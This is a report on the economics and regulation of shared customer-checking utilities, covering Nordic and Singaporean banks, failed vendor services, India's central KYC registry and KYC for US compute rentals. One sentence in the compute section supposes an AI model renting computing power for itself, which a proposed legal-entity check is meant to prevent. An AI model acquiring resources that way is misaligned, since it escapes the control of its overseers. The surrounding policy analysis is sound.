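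Banks themselves have resisted overly precise rules. In May 2026 the European Banking Federation, which represents banks across Europe, asked for more flexibility in how its members identify and verify customers. It wanted a "pragmatic approach" to place of birth and multiple nationalities, and no unnecessary re-verification of people whose identity a bank had already established (EBF, 2026). These requests are sensible for a bank with millions of old files, but that flexibility makes a shared utility harder to run, because two banks can choose differently wherever the rules give them a choice.

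AMLA had other reasons to leave firms some choice. Its standards must work for every kind of obliged entity, not only banks, and its consultation drew 325 responses. AMLA describes the standards as flexible, with options firms can consider when deciding which measures are most effective and proportionate. That may be good regulation, since a small notary's office and a large bank face different risks. But such flexible standards can set only a common minimum, and the Nordic banks had already agreed on more than 200 data points without AMLA's standards.

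Under the regulation, anyone with a stake of 25% or more generally counts as an owner, so the Swedish and Danish banks would start from the same threshold when checking the exporter. The Danish bank could still ask about the trust's 20% stake if it considered the exporter risky. It could also still ask about next year's payments, because it needs the answer to understand what this account is for.

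AMLA published two further sets of guidelines on 2 December 2026. One covers how each firm assesses the risks across its own business. Firms will still reach different conclusions and so ask different extra questions. The other covers the monitoring of existing customers. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes*, considers this set more important for anyone who works with ownership data. A utility is well suited to monitoring because it could notice that one sister had sold her shares and tell both banks at once.

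Banks will take several years to move to the new rules. They must apply the rules to new customers from July 2027 but can update existing files gradually, starting with the riskiest customers, as Mondaq reported from AMLA's public hearing. The Danish bank, which rates the exporter as riskier, might therefore update its file years before the Swedish bank does. A utility would then have to serve one bank that wanted the new information and another that still needed only the old.

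Norway, the home of DNB, would also be a problem for a Nordic utility. It is outside the EU and adopts this kind of legislation through the European Economic Area agreement, which can take longer. Sweden, Denmark and Finland could be using the new rules while Norwegian banks still followed their old national law.

The standards would therefore remove most of the national differences that Bornstein described, at least within the EU, and some of the differences between banks. A new utility like Invidem could spend less time negotiating its list of questions. It would still have to persuade banks to stop asking their own questions, pay to connect its systems to theirs, and sell enough files to cover its costs.

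Common rules might make the last of these harder. If every bank needs the same basic information in nearly the same form, the exporter can prepare one file and send it to all of them, or buy software that does so. Correspondent banks can already exchange the Wolfsberg questionnaire without joining a registry. A utility would then have to earn its money by checking the information independently and reporting changes promptly.

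## Working out whether a shared utility saves money

Invidem spent about seven times what it earned in its first year of business. Banks in Singapore compared the costs and savings of their own planned utility and dropped the project before it opened.

### Singapore's national project

The project took shape in 2017, while Singapore was still dealing with a scandal at 1MDB, a Malaysian state investment fund. Singapore had expelled two private banks, Falcon and BSI, over transactions linked to the fund. Chua Kim Leng of MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, told an industry seminar that a utility could raise the standard of checks at every bank that joined. He did not name the banks involved, according to WealthBriefingAsia's *Singapore Banks, Regulator Join Forces On New KYC Venture*.

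Ravi Menon, then the head of MAS, described the design that November in *Singapore FinTech journey 2.0* (2017). MAS was working with local and foreign banks on a utility that would handle KYC "end-to-end". It would identify customers using MyInfo, a government platform of verified personal data. It would collect and validate customers' documents, and screen customers against sanctions lists and blacklists. MyInfo had already shortened account applications by as much as 80% in a pilot with several banks. Menon hoped to have the utility in place in 2018.

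MyInfo holds data on people, so it could confirm the identity of a Singaporean finance director but could not trace a company's owners through Luxembourg. A year later, in *Singapore FinTech* (2018), Menon said that more than 20 financial institutions were using MyInfo and that Singapore had "substantially solved" KYC for individuals. He called corporate KYC far more complex and described the utility as a corporate project. ABS, the banks' association, describes the utility as one solution for the whole range of clients. The planners may have narrowed the project once MyInfo was working, or ABS may have meant every kind of company. Either way, MyInfo weakened the case for a utility. Banks could get verified data on individuals straight from the government, so the utility's savings had to come mainly from the harder cases.

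In October 2018 Menon told Bloomberg that the utility would cost more to set up than it would save the banks (Regulation Asia, 2018). He gave the same reason in his November speech, though he said the banks had made good progress in harmonising their KYC systems and connecting them to the proposed utility. Neither Menon nor the association's FAQ gives figures for the costs or savings.

The association's report on the project came out that month, and IBS Intelligence quotes its main findings. The designers had given priority to "a highly ambitious ideal", and more flexibility about compromising on the design to reduce costs could have helped. Connecting the utility to the banks' own systems would have accounted for more than a third of the project's costs, because some banks had much more advanced customer databases and workflow software than others. According to McKinsey, the banks would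 also have had to pay to move their old customer records into the utility. Asian Private Banker's *Stakeholders’ “widely divergent” needs were a challenge for halted KYC project* reports that the participants' "widely divergent" needs made the process longer and more complicated.

Wayne Johnson, who wrote the IBS Intelligence article, concludes that integration was the main reason the project failed. But if integration took not much more than a third of the budget, most of the cost was elsewhere, and cheaper integration alone might not have saved the project. Johnson also had a commercial interest, since he ran Encompass, which makes KYC software and later supplied Invidem. In the same article, he saw no reason why the Nordic project should fail if it kept to its objectives and stayed flexible.

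### How re-checking uses up the savings

A simple model with invented numbers shows what a shared utility needs in order to pay for itself. Suppose six banks have 10,000 corporate customers between them, and each customer uses 2.5 of the banks on average. Each bank checks each of its customers once a year, and the part of the check that a utility could do costs $600. Working separately, the banks make 25,000 checks a year for $15 million. A utility would make 10,000 checks for $6 million, so if the banks trusted it completely, they would save $9 million a year.

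If the banks repeat half of the pooled work, they spend $7.5 million on top of the utility's $6 million, and the saving falls to $1.5 million.

In general, let *N* be the number of customers, *k* the number of member banks each customer uses, *s* the shareable cost of a check, and *r* the re-check rate. Then:

Yearly saving = *N* × *s* × (*k*(1 − *r*) − 1)

The term *k*(1 − *r*) is the number of checks per customer that the banks stop making, and the 1 is the check that the utility makes instead. The utility breaks even when the two are equal, which happens when:

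*r* = 1 − 1/*k*

The break-even re-check rate is 60% with 2.5 banks per customer, 50% with two and 75% with four. With one bank per customer it is zero, because there is no duplicated work to remove.

This leaves out the cost of connecting the banks. If each of the six spends $10 million on integration and spreads it over five years, they pay $12 million a year between them. The project then loses $3 million a year with full trust and $10.5 million with a 50% re-check rate. If *F* is the yearly fixed cost, the break-even rate becomes:

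*r* = 1 − 1/*k* − *F*/(*N* × *k* × *s*)

The last term is the fixed cost as a share of what the banks originally spent on the shareable work. Here it is $12 million out of $15 million, or 80%. The utility could save at most 60%, so no amount of trust would make this project save money. If integration cost only $2 million per bank, the last term would be 16% and the break-even rate would be 44%.

| Re-check rate | Yearly saving before integration | After integration at $10 million per bank | After integration at $2 million per bank |
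|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $9.0 million | −$3.0 million | $6.6 million |
| 20% | $6.0 million | −$6.0 million | $3.6 million |
| 40% | $3.0 million | −$9.0 million | $0.6 million |
| 50% | $1.5 million | −$10.5 million | −$0.9 million |
| 60% | $0 | −$12.0 million | −$2.4 million |

The last column shows how legal caution can make a utility lose money. With the same technology and customers, the utility makes $6.6 million a year or loses $0.9 million depending on whether the banks repeat half its work. They have good reason to repeat it, since they are still responsible for its mistakes. But the accounts would show only that the savings were too small, so the owners might blame the software or the number of customers.

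Each 10-percentage-point increase in the re-check rate costs these banks $1.5 million a year. A safe harbor that cut the rate from 50% to 10% would therefore save them $6 million a year, but it could also shift more of the harm from missed criminals onto other people.

Menon and the association blame Singapore's failure on cost, ambition and the difficulty of bringing different banks together. Re-checking is not a documented cause. But members' differing needs can reduce savings, as re-checking does. If satisfying the most demanding member raises the utility's cost per check from $600 to $900, the saving with full trust falls from $9 million to $6 million, and the break-even re-check rate falls from 60% to 40%, even before integration costs.

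### Estimates that leave something out

A separate trial in Singapore led to a more hopeful estimate of savings. Between February and May 2017, HSBC, OCBC and the Japanese bank MUFG tested a prototype that shared customer information on a blockchain, a tamper-resistant record that several parties keep jointly. The consultancy KPMG, which helped build the prototype, estimated in *Could blockchain be the foundation of a viable KYC utility?* that such a platform could cut costs by 25–50%. It also estimated that gathering and processing information takes up to 80% of KYC effort, and that assessment and monitoring take the rest.

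These estimates are consistent with the model only if the banks trust the utility. If the $600 is 80% of a full check costing $750, banks that fully trust the utility save 48% of their whole bill, close to the top of KPMG's range. The bottom of the range corresponds to a re-check rate of about 29%. The trial showed that the platform was fast, stable and secure. It did not test whether compliance departments would stop repeating one another's work over several years, and KPMG says that banks must still validate the information they obtain. A percentage saving is also a poor guide to a project's profit until the cost of connecting the banks is subtracted.

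The model assumes that savings begin at once, but a bank first has to connect its systems and move its records. If that takes two years, the six banks save money in only three of the five years, which reduces their savings with full trust from $45 million to $27 million. In the passage that IBS Intelligence quotes, the association found no viable business case "in a projected term", so the length of that term mattered. A longer term would have given the banks more time to recover their costs, but they would also have had to predict their technology and regulation further ahead.

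Counting other omitted items would strengthen the case for pooling. Menon compared the cost with the savings "that banks will get", which leaves out their customers' savings. Suppose the exporter and companies like it spend $400 of staff time on each request for documents. With full trust, the utility removes 15,000 requests a year and saves the banks' customers $6 million. A project that loses the banks $3 million a year would leave banks and customers together $3 million better off. The banks would still be right to reject it unless customers or the government contributed to the cost.

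Banks may get part of this benefit by losing fewer customers. Fenergo's *Singapore banks grapple with client exodus amid record high KYC failures* (2025) reports that nearly 90% of the banks surveyed had lost clients over the previous year because of slow onboarding. Fenergo has an interest in this result because it sells software that speeds up onboarding, and the figure includes every bank that lost clients, however little business it lost. A bank could also speed up onboarding by improving its own process. Still, a business case that counts only staff costs probably understates what faster checks are worth.

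### Narrowing the customer group

After the project ended, ABS suggested starting smaller and dividing the market into segments. In the model, a smaller utility can save just as much or more. Suppose that 4,000 of the 10,000 customers use only one bank. The other 6,000 account for the remaining 21,000 checks, or 3.5 banks each. If the utility serves only those 6,000, the saving with full trust is still $9 million, because sharing a check saves nothing when only one bank needs it. With a 50% re-check rate, the saving rises from $1.5 million to $2.7 million, because the banks no longer pay to check each single-bank customer an average of 1.5 times. The break-even re-check rate rises from 60% to about 71%.

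A utility can choose a group of companies in which most already have several accounts, since it cannot know in advance which companies will open a second one. Large companies are an obvious choice, as they were for Invidem. Their checks also tend to cost more, so sharing each one can save more. Suppose a utility serves 2,000 large companies that use four of the six banks each, and the shareable part of a check costs $2,000. It would save $4 million a year even if the banks repeated half the work, compared with $1.5 million for the original group of 10,000.

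However, complicated companies are also the customers a cautious bank most wants to check for itself. If the re-check rate for these companies were 70%, the saving would fall to $0.8 million. A planner therefore needs to find customers who use many banks and whose files those banks will accept. Correspondent banks meet both conditions unusually well.

### Connecting the banks in stages

McKinsey advises banks to begin with a minimal product, use off-the-shelf technology where they can, and aim to create value for members within a year or two. A utility could do this by leaving the banks' systems unconnected at first. Employees could download each file from a website and enter the details by hand. If each file took $60 of an employee's time, 25,000 files would cost $1.5 million a year, far less than the $12 million for full integration. With full trust, the banks would keep $7.5 million of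 their $9 million saving. Full integration would become worthwhile only if the volume of files grew a lot or the cost of connecting fell.

Starting small also lets the banks measure the re-check rate before they commit. Suppose integration costs $20 million in total, or $4 million a year for five years, and the banks think full trust and a 50% re-check rate are equally likely. If they build at once, they gain $25 million over the five years with full trust and lose $12.5 million with a 50% re-check rate, for an average gain of $6.25 million. If they first spend $1 million on a pilot that reveals the rate, they can cancel the project if the rate is 50%, which raises their average gain to $11.5 million after the cost of the pilot.

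A pilot with too few banks can mislead them. With only two banks, a customer can use at most two members, and many will use just one. If customers use 1.4 members on average, the break-even re-check rate is only 29%, so the pilot might lose money even though a utility with all six banks would save it. The banks should therefore judge a small pilot by how often they repeat its work, and use that rate to estimate the full utility's savings.

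KPMG suggests starting instead by sharing files among the subsidiaries of one banking group in one country. This avoids negotiations between competitors, although each subsidiary still has to decide whether another's check satisfies its own duty. It would probably save less, too. KPMG reports that many large banks feel they already share information well enough internally and are more interested in sharing with other banks.

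### Making the checks cheaper

Cheaper checks can raise or lower the saving, depending on who gets them. If the utility automates its work and checks a customer for $200, while each bank would still spend $600, the saving with full trust rises from $9 million to $13 million. The break-even re-check rate rises to about 87%, so the utility could still save money even if banks re-checked most customers.

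A shared utility saves less money if checks also get cheaper for banks outside it. Singapore's government began to extend MyInfo to companies in 2019. *MyInfo Business* (Smart Nation and Digital Government Office, 2019) describes how a company can consent to having verified details of its profile, finances and ownership filled in automatically. The first pilot, with three local banks, was for assessing loans to small firms, but the same data could plainly help with KYC. It could lower costs for a utility, but also for a bank that never joined one. That bank would have little reason to repeat the check, since the government has already verified the data.

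In November 2019 Menon said that MAS was "taking another crack at" a central project, according to East & Partners' *BIS and MAS to work on centralised know-your-customer project* (2019). COSMIC, the platform that MAS opened in 2024, does not pool know-your-customer checks.

### If AI makes a bank's own checks cheap

AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, could do for every kind of check what MyInfo did for simple ones. An agent could search the company register, read the ownership chart, compare it with the exporter's form and ask the exporter for anything missing. If this cut the shareable cost of a check by 90% for banks and utility alike, the six banks would spend $1.5 million a year on separate checks instead of $15 million. Pooling could then save them at most $0.9 million. The break-even re-check rate before fixed costs would still be 60%, but even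 a modest integration bill would use up the saving.

AI could also make integration cheaper, by writing the software that connects two systems or by translating one bank's records into another's format. If the costs of integration and checks both fell by 90%, the original project would still lose $0.3 million a year with full trust, compared with $3 million before. If integration costs fell by 95% and the cost of checks by 90%, it would make $0.3 million a year. Whether the project saves money therefore depends partly on which cost falls faster. Agents can write a connection quickly, but each bank still has to test it, secure it and persuade its compliance department to use it, so the total cost of integration may fall more slowly than the cost of writing the software.

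The case for pooling gets stronger if AI makes it cheap to examine a file but not to assemble one. Suppose that $400 of the $600 goes on obtaining evidence, such as certified documents from abroad, register fees and staff time spent chasing customers, and the other $200 goes on examining it. Before AI, the utility would save $4 million a year if every bank examined every shared file again. If AI cuts the cost of examining a file to $20, separate checks cost $10.5 million a year and pooled checks cost $4.7 million, including a fresh examination by every bank, so the saving rises to $5.8 million. Each bank can still examine the files as carefully as it likes, because the banks share the cost of obtaining the evidence and repeat only the $20 examination.

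This is the best economic argument for a utility in an age of AI, but it may not last. Registers can supply their data in forms that software reads directly, and an exporter's AI agent can send the same evidence to six banks as easily as to one. Assembling a file would then become cheap too, except where it requires paying for scarce evidence, such as a factory inspection or a local investigator's report. A utility that pools the work of gathering such evidence has better prospects than one that mainly stores certificates.

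Banks also have to check the AI itself. KPMG (2026) writes that AI is becoming more complex for banks to explain, validate and govern as its uses multiply. Six banks could share some of that cost by validating one agent together, but not all of it, because the EU's outsourcing rules still require each bank to be able to explain the utility's work to its supervisor. If the banks instead buy separate agents built on the same model, they may pay six times to validate systems that tend to miss the same forged document. Checking a customer with all six agents would then add less protection than six independent checks.

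In Fenergo's survey from early 2025, only 1% of banks in Singapore had automated most of their KYC work. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the survey suggests that most of the savings from automation were still to come. This makes a long integration project risky, because sharing checks saves less as each check gets cheaper. If the cost of a check falls by 30% a year, the five-year savings that the six banks expected with full trust drop from $45 million to about $25 million. After a $20 million integration, the banks would be $5 million ahead instead of $25 million, and a re-check rate of only 10% would remove most of that. A utility that recovers its costs within a year or two faces much less of this risk.

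As checks get cheaper, banks save less labour by sharing documents. Sharing suspicions about customers remains as valuable as before, because cheaper checks don't reveal what other banks know. Falling check costs therefore favour utilities that can lawfully share suspicions.

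## Winning enough users: vendor closures and compulsory registries

The six-bank example assumed that every bank joins the utility and every customer files with it. But a utility opens with no files, so a bank that joins at the start gets nothing for its fee. Companies also have little reason to prepare a file, because their banks don't accept it yet. Several vendors tried to solve this problem in the 2010s, and two of the largest gave up in 2019. India instead made membership compulsory, and its registry now holds more than a billion records.

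### Why everyone waits

Suppose a utility charges a bank $200,000 a year. The bank has 2,000 corporate customers and saves $400 for each one on whom it finds a usable file, so it needs 500 files, or a quarter of its customers, to recover the fee. The machine-parts exporter has accounts at four banks and spends $400 of staff time a year answering each bank's questions. Preparing a file for the utility would cost it $600, so it saves money only if at least two of the banks accept the file.

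If everyone took part, the bank would gain $600,000 a year and the exporter $1,000. But the first bank to join an empty utility loses $200,000, and the first company to file loses $600, so both can be right to wait even if they want the utility to succeed. Economists call such a service a two-sided platform, because each group joins to reach the other. Once enough customers have filed, more banks find it worth joining, which brings in more customers. The number of users at which this starts is the platform's critical mass.

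A bank that distrusts the shared files needs them to cover more of its customers before joining is worthwhile. If it repeats half the work on each file, it saves only $200 per file and needs files on half its customers. Worries about liability can therefore keep banks from joining as well as reduce their savings.

Some bankers thought the early utilities were still short of critical mass. One said in Risk.net's *Banks say take-up of KYC utilities needs to improve* that documents were arriving from the big banks, "but not as many from the smaller ones". This is consistent with the two-sided problem, since a large bank may answer hundreds of counterparties with one file, while a small bank with two correspondents saves itself only two sets of answers. The early files were probably not the most useful ones, because big banks tend to be the easiest to research without a utility. The remark is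 one person's impression, though, and doesn't show how many small banks would have been enough.

### What rivals do to one another

Critical mass is harder to reach when several utilities compete. If 60% of the bank's customers, or 1,200 companies, are willing to file with one utility, and four identical utilities divide them equally, each utility gets 300.

| | One utility | Four utilities, bank joins one | Four utilities, bank joins all |
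|---|---|---|---|
| Files the bank can use | 1,200 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Saving | $480,000 | $120,000 | $480,000 |
| Fees | $200,000 | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Result for the bank | $280,000 | −$80,000 | −$320,000 |

A single utility would have paid for itself, but with four, the bank does best by joining none. The exporter loses money if each of its banks picks a different utility, because it spends $2,400 on four files to save $1,600.

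Competition also has advantages. If it pushed the fee down to $100,000, the bank would gain $20,000 by joining one of the four. Rivals could also agree on a common format and exchange files. But a vendor that halves its fee needs low costs to survive, and one that hopes to outlast its rivals has little reason to share files with them.

### The vendors' services

Before the 2015 Sibos conference in Singapore, WatersTechnology's *Progress Report* described four well-known providers' efforts to launch KYC data services. One conference panel was due to discuss whether utilities were delivering the savings banks had hoped for.

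Thomson Reuters bought GoldTier Technologies in 2013 and used its software to build Org ID, a service that did KYC work for clients. A rival service, Clarient, came from the financial industry. Its owners included the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which processes US securities trades and also used Clarient. In early 2017 Thomson Reuters bought Clarient and DTCC's company-data business, Avox. According to A-Team Insight's *Refinitiv Withdraws KYC as a Service Solution*, Steve Pulley, the executive in charge, called the purchases a "growth play".

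Thomson Reuters merged Clarient with Org ID, renamed the combined service KYC as a Service, and planned to expand it beyond its main markets, London and New York. Merging rivals is a sensible response to the two-sided problem because it puts their files in one place. It helps less if the same banks already used both services, and it doesn't make anyone trust the files more.

Markit, a financial data company, ran another service with the outsourcing firm Genpact. Markit later became part of IHS Markit, which was still in the KYC market in 2019, according to CTMfile's *KYC solutions market is horrendous*.

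Bloomberg's Entity Exchange began with five companies and a bank as users. Jim Aschmeyer, who ran international treasury at Coca-Cola, spent six months looking for partners and ended up with Bloomberg, Citi and four other large Citi customers: Merck, UPS, Cargill and Procter & Gamble. But a shared file saves little when only one bank reads it, as the savings formula shows, so Coca-Cola would have needed its other banks to join as well.

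### Why two of them closed

Bloomberg announced in 2019 that it would shut Entity Exchange, but gave no reason. CTMfile attributed the closure to insufficient demand and thought that Swift's decision that February to open its registry to companies must have contributed. It also noted that Bloomberg had withdrawn a treasury-management product in 2014, and suggested that neither product was the sort of business Bloomberg was used to. That would make the closure partly a result of Bloomberg's own strategy, and not only of weak demand.

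A little over a month later, Refinitiv, formerly Thomson Reuters' financial data business, decided to close KYC as a Service. The company promised an orderly closure but did not explain the decision, which followed a review by consultants. A-Team Insight wrote that the service was "believed to be suffering from lack of take-up" and had high overheads. CTMfile's *Refinitiv is getting out of KYC As A Service Solution* repeated this belief about take-up as fact, without new evidence, stating that Refinitiv, like Bloomberg, could not generate enough demand.

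Weak demand is still the most likely explanation, since companies seldom close a service that is growing fast. Refinitiv's decision to keep products such as World-Check, a database for screening people and companies, also supports this explanation. A bank can screen the exporter against World-Check without the exporter signing up for anything, so the database is useful even to its first buyer. But KYC as a Service also had its own data collection operation, which was probably expensive. Refinitiv may have had a reasonable number of users but too few to cover that cost.

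Banks may have stayed away from the shared utilities because there were too few files, because they had to repeat the checks anyway, or because they were waiting to see which vendor would win. Bank ownership did not guarantee outside clients either, as Invidem did not find its first client beyond its owners until 2022. Swift's registry did grow, but its members had reasons both to supply files and to read them.

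### How India made everyone join

A government can give a registry enough users by making participation compulsory. India has had a central KYC registry since 2016. The state substantially owns and controls it, and the rules apply to every "reporting entity" (India's term for an obliged entity), including banks, insurers, fund managers and brokers.

The *PML (Maintenance Of Records) Rules 2005*, published by India's financial intelligence unit (FIU-IND) and since amended, require a bank to check the identity of a customer who opens a savings account and send the record to the registry within ten days. The registry checks for duplicates and issues an identification number, which the bank passes on to the customer.

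When the shopkeeper later buys life insurance, the insurer has to ask for that number or look it up, and then download the record. Slides from the registry's operator, CERSAI (2021), give the intended order as search, download, update the record if necessary, and upload one if the customer is new. The shopkeeper must agree to the download. According to *CERSAI / CKYC Circulars*, an AI-generated index of the registry's notices, the registry has since May 2025 sent a one-time password to the customer's registered mobile phone and released the record only after receiving the password back.

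The insurer may not ask for the same documents again, with some exceptions. It can ask again if the shopkeeper's details have changed, if a document has expired, or if the record is incomplete or falls short of the current rules of the insurer's regulator. It can also ask again if it considers this necessary to verify the shopkeeper's identity or address, carry out enhanced due diligence or build a suitable risk profile. If the insurer learns of a new address, it must report it within seven days. The registry then alerts every other firm that has dealt with the shopkeeper, and those firms must update their files.

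Companies have been part of the system since April 2021, according to the index. The law also settles some questions that the Nordic banks had to negotiate. For example, every firm must identify anyone who owns more than 10% of a company, so no bank can use a 25% threshold instead.

Brokers and other securities firms already had their own shared databases, run by KYC Registration Agencies. A government notice that Taxguru reproduces lets some firms file with the central registry and retrieve records from it through these agencies. This spares them a second connection but adds another place where a record can go out of date.

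### More than a billion records

*Central KYC 2.0* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the registry held about 1.03 billion individual records at the end of 2025. By July 2026 the total was around 1.2 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian Banks, Insurers To Launch Unified Customer Identification System In August*. The two figures may not count the same things, and some people have more than one record. Even so, no voluntary utility has come close to either figure.

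Using the registry was also cheap. Gupta puts the original price of a download at about ₹1, compared with ₹20–35 for a fresh paper check. At those prices, a firm recovers the cost of its downloads if one in 20 saves it a fresh check, excluding the cost of connecting to the registry.

Yet firms often ask for the documents again. Ikigai Law's *FinTales Edition 46* (2026) gives several reasons. Firms upload records largely as PDFs and fill in different fields, so another firm may not be able to use them. The central bank requires updates within seven days, while the securities regulator sets no deadline. Customers cannot see or correct their own records, and the firm that uploaded a record has little reason to review it. The *Free Press Journal* adds that the registry contains duplicates and gaps, and that the central bank does not accept its records for all purposes.

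Some records are hard to find. According to the AI-generated index, the registry responded in December 2025 to complaints from firms that had searched for a record and found nothing, but were shown a match when they tried to upload a new one. By that point, a firm has already collected the documents again unnecessarily.

The registry's checks would not reassure a cautious compliance officer. The Central KYC Records Registry (2025) reminded firms that it rejects files in the wrong format, files with mandatory fields missing and photographs larger than 100 kilobytes. It also tries to block junk entries in fields such as names and email addresses. A good scan of a forged driving licence could therefore pass, and firms remain responsible for whether the data and documents are correct and authentic.

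The Central KYC Records Registry has also warned firms about changing customers' mobile numbers without consent, in *Modification of Customer Information (Mobile Number) without Prior Customer Consent in CKYCRR*. Changing a number is more serious than misspelling a name, because the one-time password for approving a download goes to that number. If a firm replaces the shopkeeper's number with someone else's, that person can approve downloads instead of the shopkeeper.

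### Who answers for an Indian record

India has gone further than the EU in dividing responsibility. Its rules make the firm that last verified a customer, or last sent an update, responsible for the authenticity of the customer's identity or address. But they also keep a firm that relies on another's due diligence ultimately responsible for it, so firms had reason to be unsure how far they could trust a downloaded record. In December 2025 India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (2025), amended its directions to clarify the duties of firms that upload and download records. The title of Taxmann's *RBI Shifts CKYCRR Verification Responsibility to Last-Updating Entity* summarizes the result.

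This should reduce re-checking, because an insurer that downloads the shopkeeper's record and changes nothing can point to the bank that verified it. Five months later, Ikigai Law still described repeated requests for documents, though banks may need more time to change their procedures.

If the insurer corrects the shopkeeper's address, it becomes the last firm to update the record, and the rule does not limit its responsibility to the detail it changed. The insurer must send the correction, but it has a reason to check the rest of the record first, or not to look very hard for mistakes.

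The bank that files first also has little incentive to file a careful record. Suppose that spending an extra ₹10 on the record would save each of five later firms a ₹20 check. Those firms would save ₹100 in total, and the bank would gain nothing. The registry could reward the bank by passing on the download fee, but at ₹1 a download the bank would get only ₹5, half of what it spent.

### The August launch that did not happen

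India has been preparing a new version, called CKYC 2.0 or CKYCRR 2.0, meant to fix many of these faults. Firms would submit structured data instead of PDFs, and the registry would check it in real time against the national identity and tax databases. AI would compare faces and personal details to find duplicates. Customers would see every time a firm opened their record.

Each record would also carry a confidence score indicating how accurate the information is and whether an institution has verified it. The score could matter more than the new format. At present, a bank that distrusts some records may have to re-check all of them, because it cannot tell which ones came from careful firms. If 70% of records had high scores and those scores were reliable, the bank could re-check only the other 30%.

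The launch date has slipped repeatedly. In her budget speech for 2025–26, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, promised to launch the new registry in 2025, according to PersonalFN's *Revamped Centralised KYC Soon. Here's All You Need to Know* (2025). By May 2026 the securities regulator expected it to launch in July. In late July the Free Press Journal reported that banks and insurers would start in August, with fund managers and brokers to follow.

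The August launch did not take place. Business Standard's *Govt eyes immediate launch of CKYCRR 2.0* (2026) reported that the finance ministry held a workshop on KYC on 2 December 2026 and announced that launching the new version was its "immediate priority". Free Press Journal's *One Nation, One KYC*, published the next day, also describes the launch as yet to happen. Some firms may have begun trials, since an insurance executive had expected only "some phase" to be running in August. Neither newspaper gives a reason for the delay or a new date.

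### Whether the law can compel trust

India solved its adoption problem, at least on the supply side, by requiring firms to file customer records. Each bank knew that others would file, and no vendor had to stay in business for years waiting for enough of them to join. The law also requires firms to look for an existing record before asking a customer for documents, but they can still ask if they think they need to, and many apparently do.

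Parliament or the regulators could remove those exceptions and make firms accept whatever the registry holds. That would be dangerous while the quality of the records is so uneven. A compulsory registry has to admit careless firms, which a voluntary utility can keep out, and a fraudster who fooled the most careless firm could then get an account at all the others.

Ikigai Law argues that better data will not be enough, because each regulator has set its KYC rules to suit the risks of its own sector. A firm supervised by the securities regulator does not have to treat a bank's check as sufficient. The law firm suggests a basic record that every sector accepts, with extra requirements for riskier relationships. This resembles the shared core that the Nordic banks chose, except that India's regulators could order firms to accept the record. They could also specify which confidence scores are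 high enough for a firm to skip further checks, which would give it much of the protection of a safe harbor.

The state's control over identity databases and liability rules may therefore build more trust than compulsory membership does. Compulsion even removes a useful signal, because a voluntary utility with bad records loses members, while India's registry grows whatever firms think of it. A better test of the new version will be how many accounts firms open from a downloaded record without asking the customer for anything more.

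## Applying the lessons to shared vetting of compute customers

India could order firms to share customer checks because its law already required firms to make them. US compute providers currently have a narrower duty, which comes mainly from export controls on AI chips. The Commerce Department extended those controls to some rented computing power in November 2026. It also proposed in 2024 that US cloud providers identify their foreign customers, but it had not finished that rule by April 2026.

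### From a proposal to the first rules

Egan and Heim proposed a detailed KYC scheme for compute in 2023, and credited Microsoft with an earlier call for something similar. Their scheme would cover only customers who used a very large amount of compute, measured as the total number of calculations their rented chips performed. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out this total without looking at a customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold equal to the compute used to train models like OpenAI's GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million.

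A customer above the threshold would supply much the same documents as the machine-parts exporter gives its bank. It would also say what the compute was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. The provider would report customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as a company with unclear funding or one that wanted far more compute than the leading models need. Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that each customer was a legitimate legal entity, so that an AI model could not rent computers for itself.

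In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a lighter check on many more customers. US firms that rent out computing infrastructure would have to verify the identity of foreign account holders, under a plan from the department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024). The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared this to the identification programs banks have long had. The plan also covered foreign resellers and would let the Commerce Secretary grant exemptions (Arnold & Porter, *Dept of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS*, 2024). Firms would also have to report dealings with foreign customers that could lead to the training of a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks (Gibson Dunn, *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*).

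The department took comments until 29 April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* still listed the proposal as "processing consultation". The proposal was meant to carry out two presidential orders. President Trump revoked one, Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025. The other, which Trump himself issued in January 2021, called for the identity check, so the department could still finish that part.

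In 2009 and again in 2014, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the position that its export controls did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced US chips could therefore rent them in another country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows this gap. It requires a license for advanced chips that will give certain companies access to "a significant volume of computing power" through an overseas data center. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (The US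 government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

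Total processing performance (TPP) measures how much computing capacity a customer has at one time, while Egan and Heim's threshold measures the total number of calculations the customer makes. A customer with 700 H100s could stay under the rule's TPP threshold for years while its total number of calculations kept rising.

### Finding the ultimate parent

The rule covers customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Suppose a start-up headquartered in Dublin wants to rent 1,000 H100s from a data center in Finland. A Cayman Islands company owns the start-up, and a company headquartered in Shenzhen owns the Cayman company. The chips need a license because the start-up's ultimate parent is Chinese. The bureau decides applications case by case.

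If the Shenzhen company held only 30% and a dozen funds held the rest, the company might not count as the parent. The data center would still have to look for the stake, because the bureau expects "robust due diligence" on customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

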